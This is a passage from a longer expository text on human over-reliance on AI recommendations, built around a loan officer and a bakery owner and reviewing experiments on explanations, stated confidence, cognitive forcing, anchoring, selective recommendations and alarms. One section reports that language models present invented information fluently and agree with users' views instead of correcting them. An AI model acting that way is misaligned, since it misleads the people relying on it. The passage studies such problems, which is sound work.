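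The argument is easiest to follow with numbers. Suppose the lender's system is wrong 20% of the time, a careful check would catch three-quarters of its errors, and the officer never rejects a right recommendation after checking. If getting a decision right is worth an hour of her time to her, then

gain from checking = share wrong × share of errors caught × value of a right decision

which is 0.20 × 0.75 × 60, or nine minutes. She should check whenever it takes less than nine minutes and otherwise follow the recommendation. If she can check equally well by reading the applicant's accounts or by verifying the explanation, she will choose the quicker method.

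| | Time to read the accounts | Time to check the explanation | Without an explanation, she | With an explanation, she |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple accounts | 5 minutes | 4 minutes | Checks | Checks |
| Complicated accounts, short explanation | 20 minutes | 2 minutes | Follows without checking | Checks |
| Complicated accounts, long explanation | 20 minutes | 15 minutes | Follows without checking | Follows without checking |

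Explaining a recommendation reduces over-reliance on it only when the accounts being reviewed are complicated and the explanation is short, because users don't read long ones. When the accounts are simple, an explanation saves users a minute, but they would have checked the recommendation anyway.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI in harder mazes but not in easy ones, and the reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to understand. People also over-relied less when a correct answer paid more. In the last experiment, participants placed a higher monetary value on explanations when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to understand.

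When a task is harder, more people would follow the system blindly if it gave no explanation, so a short explanation can prevent more over-reliance. But difficulty alone does not make an explanation worth checking. In the example, the officer ignores a 15-minute explanation however long the accounts are.

The account also implies that improving the system makes people less likely to check it. If the lender's model were wrong only 5% of the time, the gain from checking would fall from 9 minutes to 2.25 minutes, and the two-minute check would barely be worthwhile. An officer could stop checking without being lazy or biased, though she might be giving the bakery owner's interests too little weight.

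These experiments show that explanations can reduce over-reliance without an extra step that forces people to think. It is less clear how far this applies to lending. Tracing a route through a maze shows whether it reaches the exit, but a loan officer can confirm both late payments and still not know whether the bakery owner will default. She also can't be sure in advance how long a check will take or how many errors it will catch. People in the experiments responded to effort and reward, but misplaced trust, which Vasconcelos and colleagues did not examine, could also have affected their decisions.

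In Tian Lu's field experiment, loan evaluators chose better overrides when they could see the algorithm's main signals. This suggests that quick checks can also help with real loans. Noticing that two signals contradict each other takes much less time than assessing the applicant from scratch.

### Trust, responsibility and confidence

An explanation can change both what people think of a system and how easily they can check it. Matschak and colleagues examined both effects in an experiment with 200 people, who judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants could change their answers after seeing the system's recommendation. The researchers randomly assigned 102 participants to receive feature attributions and the other 98 to receive none. They also altered some of the data so that the system was right only half of the time.

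Over the 12 tasks, participants switched from a right answer to the system's wrong one about once on average and corrected a wrong answer 0.6 times. Afterwards, they rated how clear the system's reasoning was, how competent it seemed and how responsible it was for the outcome.

In the researchers' statistical model, participants who found the system's reasoning clearer were misled slightly more often overall (a coefficient of 0.173). Among participants who considered the system equally competent and responsible, those who found its reasoning clearer were misled less often (−0.255). But participants who found the reasoning clearer also tended to consider the system more competent and more responsible, and participants with those views were misled more often. These indirect relationships added up to 0.428, which outweighed the direct one.

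The study doesn't establish that the explanations caused this, because the researchers randomly assigned explanations but not how clear, competent or responsible the system seemed. Some participants may have followed the system and then rated it highly to justify doing so, as Skitka's students may also have done. Explanations increased perceived clarity by a modest 0.192, so their implied effect through clarity is 0.192 × 0.173, or about 0.03. The simple correlation between receiving explanations and being misled was 0.105, which could easily arise by chance with 200 people.

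Matschak and colleagues suggest reminding users that the final decision remains theirs. They did not test this, and in Skitka's study, telling students they must verify the aid's instructions made no significant difference. Matschak's results suggest that explanations may have little net effect because closer scrutiny and greater deference offset each other.

Explanations may also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to solve puzzles by choosing the picture that completed a pattern. Participants answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and once more after seeing an explanation. They knew the AI had previously been right about 76% of the time.

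| | Before any help | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved accuracy without raising confidence. The explanation did not improve accuracy, but it raised confidence by 0.2 points. Although this increase was small, an officer who feels surer of a refusal might be less willing to reconsider it when the bakery owner complains.

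This procedure separates the effect of the explanation from that of the answer, but it may understate how persuasive explanations are. Participants read the explanation only after they had seen the AI's answer and decided whether to adopt it, whereas an officer who sees a recommendation and its reasons together has not yet committed to a decision.

### Splitting a recommendation into parts

A system can also show the separate assessments behind its recommendation. A lender's system might assess a bakery owner's bank records and photographs of his shop separately, then give an overall recommendation. If the two assessments conflict, the loan officer has a reason to look more closely.

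In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether used cars in German listings were reasonably priced or overpriced. All participants saw the AI's overall verdict. Half also saw two separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the technical details, and half of each group received written explanations. The AI was correct on 75% of the listings.

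| What participants saw | Right verdicts followed | Wrong verdicts followed | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 56% | 61.8% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72% | 64% | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict with an explanation | 72% | 60% | 63.9% |
| Overall and separate verdicts, all with explanations | 77% | 65% | 66.9% |

Explanations significantly improved accuracy in the researchers' planned test, but separate verdicts did not. Separate verdicts made people more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. People with explanations followed significantly more correct verdicts, but the increase in incorrect verdicts they followed was not statistically significant.

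Most of the improvement came from following the AI more often. Participants who saw only the overall verdict followed it in 65% of cases, and those who saw separate verdicts and explanations followed it in 74%. If both groups had followed the AI at these rates but chosen the cases at random, their accuracy would have been 57.4% and 62.1%, a gap of 4.6 points, compared with the actual gap of 5.1. In signal detection terms, the second group was much readier to accept verdicts (c was −0.56, compared with −0.31) but hardly any better at judging them (d′ was 0.38, compared with 0.31). Participants would have been 75% accurate if they had accepted every verdict.

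Showing people that separate verdicts agreed raised the share of correct verdicts they followed from 71% to 80%, but it also raised the share of incorrect verdicts they followed from 62.5% to 75%. Showing them that the verdicts disagreed had almost no effect.

Mishra and colleagues chose listings on which the AI was equally accurate whether or not its separate verdicts agreed, so agreement was no evidence that the AI was right. Many participants still seem to have treated agreement as confirmation. All the verdicts also came from the same language model, so two could agree because of the same mistake. An officer who sees "deny" from both a bank-record assessment and a shop assessment might similarly think she has two independent opinions.

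In a real system, disagreement between assessments might be a useful warning. The researchers suggest showing separate assessments only when they conflict and telling users what the conflict means for reliability. The experiment doesn't show whether that would work, partly because participants received no feedback that could teach them what disagreement meant. They also earned a fixed fee regardless of how many prices they judged correctly, so on Vasconcelos and colleagues' account they had little reason to check carefully.

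### Explanations and underlying evidence

A system can let the user examine the evidence instead of explaining its reasoning. For the bakery owner, this might mean putting his bank statements one click away from the recommendation. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, studied how people use explanations and evidence. They asked 208 people to assess eight factual claims with the help of an AI that judged each claim true or false and stated its certainty. One group read explanations of the verdict, another read explanations of the AI's uncertainty, and a third received no real explanation. Everyone could open the two documents the AI had based its verdict on.

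Participants decided whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. They used 73% of its correct verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones. The kind of explanation did not significantly affect either rate. The explanations also did not significantly increase over-reliance, although some earlier research would have predicted an increase.

The evidence may have made the explanations less important. Participants said they based 68% of their decisions on the evidence and 52% on the explanations. Among participants without explanations, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations. Explanations seem to have replaced some of the reading, which saves time when they are accurate but could leave errors unnoticed when they are not. However, some participants said that comparing an explanation with the documents helped them spot faulty reasoning.

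We can't tell from this experiment how much the evidence reduced over-reliance, because every group had it. People who read more of it might also have been more careful already. Participants who trusted the AI less reported using the evidence more, while those who trusted it more reported using its explanations more. Choosing "more research" is also easier than overriding a recommendation, since the participant does not have to commit to a different answer. A loan officer who can postpone a decision might question more recommendations than one who must approve or deny the loan immediately.

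The placement of evidence probably matters too. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources. In their own experiment, the documents opened beside the AI's verdict, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. The tasks differed in other ways, but the results fit the idea that people check more when checking takes less effort, since opening a document on the same screen is easier than searching a website.

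Evidence can also persuade people for poor reasons. When Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources, some participants instead judged credibility by the presence of statistics. Similarly, a bank statement full of figures might reassure an officer even if it belongs to another applicant.

### Fluent explanations from language models

A language model can explain a recommendation in ordinary sentences and answer follow-up questions. An officer who can't interpret "+4 points" may understand a paragraph about late payments, and she can ask the model where it found them. This should make the recommendation easier to check.

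But language models can also make errors harder to notice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* describes how they can present invented information in the same fluent and often confident style as facts. Their answers can also look like an expert's, with citations and neat organisation that users may mistake for signs of reliability. Language models also tend to agree with their users, so if the officer types that the bakery owner looks like a poor risk, the model may give reasons for her view instead of correcting it.

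Two further experiments by Cohen and colleagues suggest that the effect of such explanations depends on the task. In the first, 100 people solved visual puzzles, most of them with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. Of the four groups with the AI, one saw only its answer. The other three also saw either a written explanation from a language model, a map of influential parts of the picture, or the probability that the AI gave each possible answer. People without the AI were 24.6% accurate, while the groups with it ranged from 53.5% to 60.5%. None of the additions significantly improved accuracy.

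People shown written explanations adopted 84% of the AI's right answers, but when it was wrong they found the correct answer only 16% of the time. For people shown probabilities, the figures were 76% and 37.5%. Each group had only 20 people and the differences were not statistically significant, so this is at most weak evidence that the explanations persuaded people to follow the AI even when it was wrong.

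The second experiment used LSAT questions, with another 80 people and an AI that was again right 60% of the time.

| What participants saw | Right answers adopted | Wrong answers corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

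People who saw the language model's explanations adopted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones, so the explanations did more than increase compliance. They were the only group to outperform the AI. This differs from what Bansal and colleagues found, even though Cohen and colleagues reused the Bansal team's expert explanations for the comparison.

A plausible reason for the difference between the two tasks is that written explanations are easier to check for LSAT questions than for visual puzzles. An LSAT question consists of an argument in words, so a reader can compare each step of an explanation with the text. To check a written description of a visual puzzle, she has to match the words to shapes and work out the pattern again. If so, an officer might benefit more from a written explanation of an inconsistency in the bakery owner's application than from an explanation of a pattern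 across thousands of variables.

The experiments did not measure how much effort it took to check the AI's answers, and the visual and LSAT tasks used different AI systems. The LSAT result comes from groups of 20 people who each answered ten questions. Cohen and colleagues also report identical test statistics for accuracy and for correcting errors, which may be a copying mistake, so the finding about correcting errors is less certain than the one about accuracy. Even the best group left more than half of the AI's wrong answers uncorrected.

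### Stated confidence

A system can show its confidence in a recommendation as a number or in words. If that confidence matches how often the system is right, officers can focus their checking on recommendations that are more likely to be wrong, such as a "deny" with 55% confidence rather than one with 95%.

People do respond to such figures. Warren and colleagues' participants used the AI's verdict for 63% of claims when its stated certainty was high and 47% when it was low. Following the more certain verdicts would be sensible with a well-calibrated system, but the researchers had balanced the claims so that the AI was right equally often at both levels. Its stated certainty therefore did not indicate accuracy, much like agreement between the separate verdicts in Mishra and colleagues' experiment.

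Confidence figures can also be hard to interpret. In one case, Warren and colleagues' AI judged a claim false with 31% certainty. The figure reflected how evenly the model had divided its probability between "true" and "false", not the chance that its verdict was right. A reader who confused the two might conclude that the claim was probably true, since there were only two options. An officer who sees "deny, 31% certain" would need to know which of the two the number measures before she could use it.

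Uncertainty expressed in words may be easier to understand. Warren and colleagues cite research in which language models reduced over-reliance by beginning answers with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". Their own longer explanations of uncertainty confused some participants and did not significantly change reliance on the AI compared with ordinary explanations. Hedges also have to appear in the right places, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* warns that language models do not reliably express their uncertainty. If a model hedges every recommendation, officers can't tell which ones to check. If it hedges the wrong ones, they may check correct refusals and accept mistaken ones.

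In the visual-puzzle experiment, people who saw the AI's probabilities were 60.5% accurate. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5% if a simple rule had accepted the AI's answer whenever its first choice had a much higher probability than its second, and kept the person's answer otherwise. This suggests that participants did not fully use the information in the probabilities. However, the researchers applied the rule after the experiment to the same responses, so it might do less well with new puzzles.

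## When the recommendation appears and what form it takes

A loan officer who sees "deny" at the top of the bakery owner's file may read the rest differently from one who reads the file first. The lender can change this order without changing the model or the reasons shown. The lender can also leave out the recommendation, provide one for only some applicants, or replace the screen of figures with a chat assistant.

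### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency to start from the first figure one sees and adjust it too little. Suppose an officer working alone would put the bakery owner's risk of default at 6%. If she sees the system's estimate of 12% before she reads the file, she may look for reasons to lower it and stop at 11%. If she writes down 6% before seeing the estimate, she may then raise her figure to 8%. The lender refuses anyone above 10%, so the bakery owner gets his loan only in the second case, although the officer had the same information in both.

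Her own first answer can also act as an anchor. After writing down 6%, she may defend it even if the system's estimate reflects something she missed. Asking her to answer first therefore helps only if her first answer is good or if writing it down makes her think harder. If the system's estimates are usually closer to the truth than hers, reducing their influence on her could make her decisions worse.

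A designer can choose between at least four sequences:

| Sequence | What the officer does | Where her judgement starts | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice first | Sees "deny", reads as much of the file as she likes, decides | The recommendation | She stops reading |
| Own answer first | Reads the file, records an answer, sees "deny", keeps or changes her answer | Her own answer | She defends it |
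| Advice on request | Reads the file, clicks to see the recommendation if she wants it, decides | Her own impression, unless she clicks at once | She always clicks at once, or never clicks |
| Advice after a delay | Opens the file, waits 30 seconds, sees "deny", decides | Whatever she thought of while waiting | She checks her email while waiting |

Recording an answer forces the officer to commit to one, whereas a delay or a button only gives her a chance to think. But an officer who has pressed a button to ask for a recommendation may be more willing to consider it, because people sometimes resist unsolicited advice that contradicts them.

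### Cognitive forcing

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared all four sequences. They argue that people decide whether to follow the AI based on a general opinion of its competence, and rarely examine each recommendation and its explanation. They borrowed a remedy from medicine called cognitive forcing, which adds a step that makes people think before they accept an answer. Doctors, for example, use checklists and pause before settling on a diagnosis.

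In the experiment, 199 people recruited online looked at photos of meals. They had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar, choosing from about ten options at each step. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested four replacements, with the estimated reduction in carbohydrates and similarity in flavour for each.

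Two versions of the interface showed this advice immediately, and one of them also stated the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure. Three other versions used cognitive forcing. One showed the advice only on request, another only after participants had answered for themselves, and the third only after displaying the message "AI is processing the image" for 30 seconds. A sixth version had no AI.

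Cognitive forcing significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and explanation immediately, but participants still followed some wrong suggestions in cases where they would have done better alone. They also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, which they found more difficult and trusted less. Less trust in a system that makes mistakes isn't necessarily bad, but if a lender lets its officers choose whether to use the model, some could stop using it because they dislike the interface.

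On average, cognitive forcing also brought greater benefits to people with a high "need for cognition", the psychological term for how much a person enjoys and seeks out mental effort. A lender that introduced it might therefore help the officers who already think carefully more than those who prompted the change.

Reducing over-reliance does not always improve decisions, because people may also reject more good advice. In the experiment by Tejeda and colleagues (2022), described earlier, people who answered before seeing the recommendation were less accurate. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations that are easy to check can also reduce over-reliance, without a forcing step. Forcing seems most useful when the system's errors have serious consequences and people can spot them by looking more closely.

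### Presenting risk scores

Answering before seeing the recommendation worked better in an earlier experiment on lending and criminal justice. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 732 people to predict whether borrowers would default. Another 1,156 predicted whether defendants released before trial would be arrested again or fail to appear in court. Each participant read 40 short profiles of real cases and gave a probability for each, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10.

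Participants earned more for better predictions, which the researchers scored as follows:

accuracy score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the borrower defaults and 0 if he repays. If the bakery owner repays, a prediction of 10% scores 0.99, a prediction of 50% scores 0.75, and a prediction of 100% scores 0. To compare designs, Green and Chen calculated how much of the model's advantage over unaided people each design captured:

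gain = (score with the design − score without the model) / (model's own score − score without the model)

| What participants saw | Pretrial score | Pretrial gain | Loan score | Loan gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The profile only | 0.750 | 0 | 0.757 | 0 |
| The profile and the model's estimate | 0.774 | 0.46 | 0.802 | 0.68 |
| The profile, then the estimate after a first prediction | 0.782 | 0.60 | 0.813 | 0.82 |
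| The profile and estimate, then the real outcome after each prediction | 0.751 | 0.01 | 0.779 | 0.33 |
| (The model alone) | 0.803 | 1 | 0.823 | 1 |

Another group saw the estimate already filled in as their answer, and a further group saw it with the factors that had most raised or lowered it. Neither group's accuracy differed significantly from that of people who saw the plain estimate.

People who predicted first did best on both tasks, but the advantage was small. Green and Chen calculate that showing people the plain estimate from a model about 1% better would have helped as much. Those who predicted first also made much of their improvement over people without the model before they saw the estimate for the case. Their first predictions scored 0.772 on the pretrial task and 0.799 on the loan task, which accounted for about 70% and 75% of that improvement.

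The researchers suggest that seeing the model's estimates trained participants to make better predictions about later cases. On the loan task, first predictions improved sharply after just one case. Participants can't have learned much about lending from one case, so they may mainly have learned what a sensible estimate looks like when about a quarter of borrowers default. An experienced loan officer already knows this and might gain less from answering first.

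Answering first does not seem to have helped by making people more sceptical. Across the designs, participants scored better the more often their predictions matched the model's, as expected with a model more accurate than they were. This may explain the difference from the results of Tejeda and colleagues, whose participants followed the AI less when they answered first.

Telling people what happened in each case made their predictions worse. On the pretrial task, 42.9% of this group's first predictions matched the model's, but an average of only 26.4% of their later ones did. A borrower either defaults or repays, and many participants responded by making predictions closer to 0% or 100%. Someone who learns that a borrower with a 20% risk has defaulted may conclude that the model was wrong, even though one in five such borrowers is expected to default. A lender that wants its officers to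 learn from outcomes could show them results for groups of similar loans instead.

None of the designs reliably led people to rely more on the model when its predictions were better. Explanations had this effect in the loan task but the opposite effect in the pretrial task. People were also poor judges of their own accuracy. Among those who predicted loans before seeing the estimate, the more confident participants did slightly worse.

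The order also affected racial bias on the pretrial task. When the model's estimate was higher than the average prediction of people without it, participants who saw the plain estimate moved about 50% of the way towards it for Black defendants and 12% for white defendants. This 38-percentage-point gap fell to 7 among people who predicted first. The two gaps aren't quite comparable, because the researchers measured the movement of people who predicted first from their own initial answers, which could already have been biased.

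A simpler measure avoids this problem by comparing final predictions with the model's estimates. Among people who saw the plain estimate, deviations from it were 2.3 percentage points further towards higher risk for Black defendants than for white defendants. Among people who made their own prediction first, the difference was 0.6 points. Predicting first therefore probably reduced bias, at least among these participants, who were members of the public rather than judges.

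### Evidence without a verdict

All of these designs eventually give the person an answer. Tim Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Queensland, has proposed an alternative called evaluative AI, which provides evidence for and against each option without recommending any of them. If the officer is considering a loan to the bakery owner, the system might show his eight years in business as a reason to lend and his two late payments as a reason not to. If she then considers a smaller loan, it would show the evidence for and against that.

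Miller distinguishes between judging the options and judging the advice. An officer who sees "deny" has to ask whether the bakery owner will repay and also whether the model is right about him. With evaluative AI, she can concentrate on the bakery owner, but she still has to judge whether the evidence is accurate and complete. A system can favour one option by selecting which evidence to show.

Benk and Miller tested this idea with the word puzzles described earlier, in which participants judged whether a theme was present in a set of words. One group had no AI. Three groups received recommendations, one with nothing added, one with an explanation and signs of uncertainty, and one with tools for exploring other interpretations. The last group had the tools but no recommendation.

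The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but they did differ in how much evidence people needed before saying yes. In the researchers' statistical model, a higher response threshold means more reluctance to say yes, and the threshold for people without AI was 1.16.

| What participants had | Change in threshold compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with explanation | −0.34 |
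| Recommendation with exploration tools | −0.21 |
| Exploration tools only | −0.09 (not significant) |

Adding exploration tools to a recommendation did not undo its effect on the threshold. People who had only the exploration tools stayed closer to those working alone, although their estimated shift was still about half that of people given a plain recommendation. They also took longer, averaging 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for the plain-recommendation group.

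A lower threshold for predicting default can matter even when accuracy stays the same. Suppose loan officers assess 100 applicants, half of whom would default, and flag those they think will. With one design, they correctly flag 30 of the 50 who would default and wrongly flag 10 of the other 50. With another, they correctly flag 36 and wrongly flag 16. They are right 70% of the time with both designs, but with the second, six more creditworthy applicants don't get loans.

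Benk and Miller call this shift a "hidden bias", but whether it is harmful depends on which kind of error is worse. Without AI, people were very reluctant to say yes. The recommendations moved them towards a neutral threshold, though they remained on the cautious side of it. If missing a theme were worse than reporting one that wasn't there, the shift would have been an improvement, although it would still be a problem for an employer who did not know about it.

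The shift also developed with use. Participants completed ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without. Those who received recommendations, with or without explanations, lowered their thresholds significantly between the two stages, but those with no AI or only the exploration tools did not. All groups became better at detecting themes, and the group with only the exploration tools improved most.

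The researchers conclude that experts are as susceptible to the shift as novices. Their "experts" were members of the public who knew more about the task, not professionals. Greater knowledge was associated with better detection of themes but not with a higher or lower threshold. This is only indirect evidence for the conclusion, because people with more knowledge could have the same average threshold as others but respond differently to recommendations. A direct test would compare how far each design moved the thresholds of experts and novices.

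Professionals may want kinds of help that fall between a list of facts and a recommended decision. For *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) observed and interviewed six intensive-care teams and asked 25 physicians to think aloud as they planned treatment for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physicians used interfaces that combined eight kinds of information, including unusual features of the case, what other doctors had done, and recommended plans.

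In one interface, the physician selected a treatment plan, and the system predicted the patient's risk of needing a further drug under that plan. It also showed how often doctors had chosen the plan for similar patients. Some kinds of information helped physicians resolve contradictions, and others led them to consider alternatives. Physicians found the information more valuable when it fitted their current goals and added to what they knew.

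Sivaraman and colleagues studied how physicians reason, so their results don't show whether these interfaces reduce over-reliance. Some of the information could also work much like a recommendation. A physician who learns that most of her colleagues chose a particular plan might follow it as readily as if the system had recommended it.

### Recommending only some of the time

A system can also give a verdict in some cases and stay silent in others. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, provide a model for deciding when it should do so. For each applicant, they consider what the person would decide if the system said "deny", said "approve" or made no recommendation. An officer who would refuse the bakery owner if left to herself can respond in four ways:

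| Her response to the system | If it says "deny" | If it says nothing | If it says "approve" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | Denies | Denies | Denies |
| Follows it | Denies | Denies | Approves |
| Defies it | Approves | Denies | Denies |
| Reverses her decision whenever it says anything | Approves | Denies | Approves |

McLaughlin and Spiess assume that a recommendation never pushes people away from what it recommends, which rules out the last two rows. The officer's decision then depends on what she would do without a recommendation and whether she would follow one:

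decision = the recommendation, if the system makes one and she follows it; otherwise, her own decision

In this model, a recommendation matters only if it changes the decision. The designer therefore needs to know how well the system performs in the cases where its recommendation would change the decision, which may be very different from its overall performance.

For example, suppose 70 out of 100 applicants with a certain credit history would repay. A model that uses only credit history should predict that each of them will repay, and most designers would have it recommend approval. But loan officers also meet the applicants. Without a recommendation, they approve 65, of whom 62 would repay, and refuse 35, of whom 27 would default, so they make 89 correct decisions. A recommendation to approve can change only the 35 refusals, and if the officers always followed it, they would make only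 70 correct decisions, so the system should give no recommendation for these applicants.

The researchers tested their approach with 1,083 people in an online hiring game. Each participant decided whether to hire each of 25 imaginary applicants. Participants knew which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm's only input was the applicant's personality type, labelled A to E. All engineering applicants were good, as were 60% of those in sales and 40% of those in communications. Someone who made the best possible use of either the job or the personality type alone would be right 76% of the time.

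Participants worked either without recommendations or with one of four algorithms. The "predictive" algorithm made the most accurate recommendation it could from the personality type. The "complementary" algorithm ignored engineers, because participants already knew they should hire them, and made the best recommendation for everyone else. The other two algorithms were the same as these, except that they made no recommendation for personality types B and C.

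| Algorithm | Type A | Types B and C | Type D | Type E | Correct decisions | Recommendations overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 69.5% | – |
| Predictive | Don't hire | Hire | Hire | Hire | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Predictive, with gaps | Don't hire | – | Hire | Hire | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Complementary | Don't hire | Hire | Hire | Don't hire | 81.6% | 25.6% |
| Complementary, with gaps | Don't hire | – | Hire | Don't hire | 80.1% | 28.2% |

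The predictive and complementary algorithms differed only in their advice on type E applicants. Most of these applicants were good, but only because the group included engineers. The complementary algorithm advised against hiring any type E applicants and left participants to make exceptions for the engineers, which they often did.

The researchers' figures imply that an employer who always followed the complementary algorithm would be right 72% of the time, compared with 76% for the predictive one. Yet participants made better decisions with the complementary algorithm, and they overrode it more often. An employer who chose between the two by their own accuracy, or by how often people complied with them, would have picked the predictive algorithm, which led to worse decisions.

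Withholding recommendations had less consistent effects. It raised the share of correct decisions by 2.6 percentage points with the predictive algorithm. With the complementary algorithm it lowered the share by 1.5 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the four algorithms, a perfectly rational person would do best with the complementary one that withheld some recommendations, making only one mistake in 25 decisions. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that people decide somewhat randomly when they get no recommendation and do worse with more complicated algorithms. They also cite Noti and Chen (2023), who found that people relied more on advice when the system sometimes withheld it.

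These participants understood their algorithm much better than most users would. They could see its recommendation for each personality type, and the researchers had excluded people who failed a test on how the game worked. Even so, 376 of the 961 participants with an algorithm got at least one question about it wrong. The benefits were larger among those who answered every question correctly and mostly not significant among the rest. A complementary system could do harm if officers mistake its advice for a complete assessment and, for example, refuse a type E engineer.

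Designers also rarely know in advance which mistakes people will make. McLaughlin and Spiess propose learning this from decisions people made without the system. A lender would look for groups of applicants whom officers usually refuse but who would mostly repay, and recommend approving them. It would recommend refusing groups whom officers approve but who mostly default, and otherwise say nothing. (The exact cut-offs depend on the cost of each kind of error.)

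This approach assumes that people are at least as likely to follow a recommendation when their own decision would be wrong as when it would be right. Berger and colleagues found that people adopted right advice more often than wrong advice, which gives this assumption some support. A harder problem is that lenders can identify bad approvals more easily than bad refusals, so a system trained only on known mistakes would tend to recommend more refusals.

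### Summaries and error warnings

Systems also differ in how much they condense the information behind a recommendation. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, studied this with a recruiting dashboard, a screen that summarises data on applicants to help a recruiter choose between them. Some participants saw highly aggregated data and others more detailed data. Before the task, the researchers gave participants general information about the system, warned them that it could make errors, or told them that they were responsible for the decision.

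Participants who checked the information more thoroughly chose more suitable applicants. Those who were warned about errors checked more and thought they had made better decisions, but telling people they were responsible did not increase checking. This fits Skitka's experiment, in which explaining the possible errors helped more than telling people to verify. Unlike a reminder of responsibility, a warning about errors gives people something to look for.

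Kupfer and colleagues also recommend showing less aggregated data, but their evidence for this is less clear. Participants with highly aggregated data spent less time on the part of the dashboard that displayed it. They may have examined it less carefully, or just needed less time to read a summary. Checking is also only correlated with good choices, and more capable recruiters might both check more and choose better.

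### A chat assistant or a dashboard

A chat assistant condenses information further by answering the user's question directly. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) compared a chat assistant with a dashboard in an experiment with 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries. Both interfaces used the same data about a simulated factory. The managers completed three tasks in order of difficulty, starting with finding the day with the lowest energy consumption.

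| | Average accuracy score, chat | Average accuracy score, dashboard | Time, chat | Time, dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest task | 93% | 86% | 81 seconds | 118 seconds |
| Middle task | 87% | 83% | 209 seconds | 181 seconds |
| Hardest task | 47% | 50% | 380 seconds | 339 seconds |

Managers with the chat assistant found the work less demanding than those with the dashboard, and they were faster and more accurate, but all three advantages shrank as the tasks became harder. On the hardest task, they were slightly slower and less accurate, though these differences could be due to chance. These advantages probably shrank because a dashboard keeps many figures in view at once, while a chat user has to remember earlier answers or scroll back to compare them. However, everyone did the tasks in the same order, so managers may also have become more used to the dashboard by the time they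 reached the hardest one.

After each task, the managers rated how likely they would be to act on the interface's information alone. Their ratings did not differ significantly between the chat assistant and the dashboard, with or without a colleague's second opinion. But if they could first verify the information with another analytical tool, managers were more willing to act with the chat assistant than with the dashboard.

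These answers describe the managers' intentions rather than their actual behavior. Figliè and colleagues did not measure how often managers accepted right and wrong answers from the assistant, so we can't tell from the experiment whether chat leads to more over-reliance. A manager who says she would check an answer elsewhere may not do so when the assistant answers in a few seconds and the other tool would take ten minutes to open and search.

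## Alarms and alerts

McLaughlin and Spiess's hiring algorithms sometimes gave no recommendation, which left participants to decide for themselves. An alarm also appears only in some cases, but users can learn something from its absence. Suppose the lender installs software that warns loan officers about forged bank statements. If an officer opens the bakery owner's file and sees no warning, she learns that the software found nothing suspicious, and she may skip a check she would otherwise have made.

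### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer (2004) distinguishes two responses to a warning system. Compliance is acting on an alarm, and reliance is taking no precautions while the alarm is silent. An officer complies if she phones the bank after a warning, and relies if she doesn't phone when there is no warning. Research on recommendations uses "reliance" more broadly, to cover following any advice.

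Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012) explain in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task* that these responses should depend on different information. How readily the officer acts on an alarm should depend on the system's positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are true, and how far she relaxes in silence should depend on its negative predictive value, the share of silent cases in which nothing is wrong. False alarms lower the positive value and misses lower the negative one, so we would expect false alarms to weaken compliance and misses to weaken reliance on silence.

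### Why most alarms about rare events are false

An alarm can be fairly accurate and still be wrong most of the times it sounds. Suppose 2% of bank statements are forgeries. The software flags 90% of the forgeries (its sensitivity, in the medical sense rather than d′) and stays silent on 90% of genuine statements (its specificity). By Bayes' theorem,

share of alarms that are true = (base rate × sensitivity) / [base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)]

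which is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.098), or 15.5%. Out of 10,000 applications, 200 contain a forgery and the software flags 180 of them, but it also flags 980 of the 9,800 genuine ones. Silence, by contrast, is correct in 8,820 of 8,840 cases, or 99.8%.

An officer who dismissed every alarm would be right about 84.5% of them. Whether she should dismiss one depends on what a check costs and what it could prevent. Checking is worthwhile if

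share of alarms that are true × loss prevented > cost of checking

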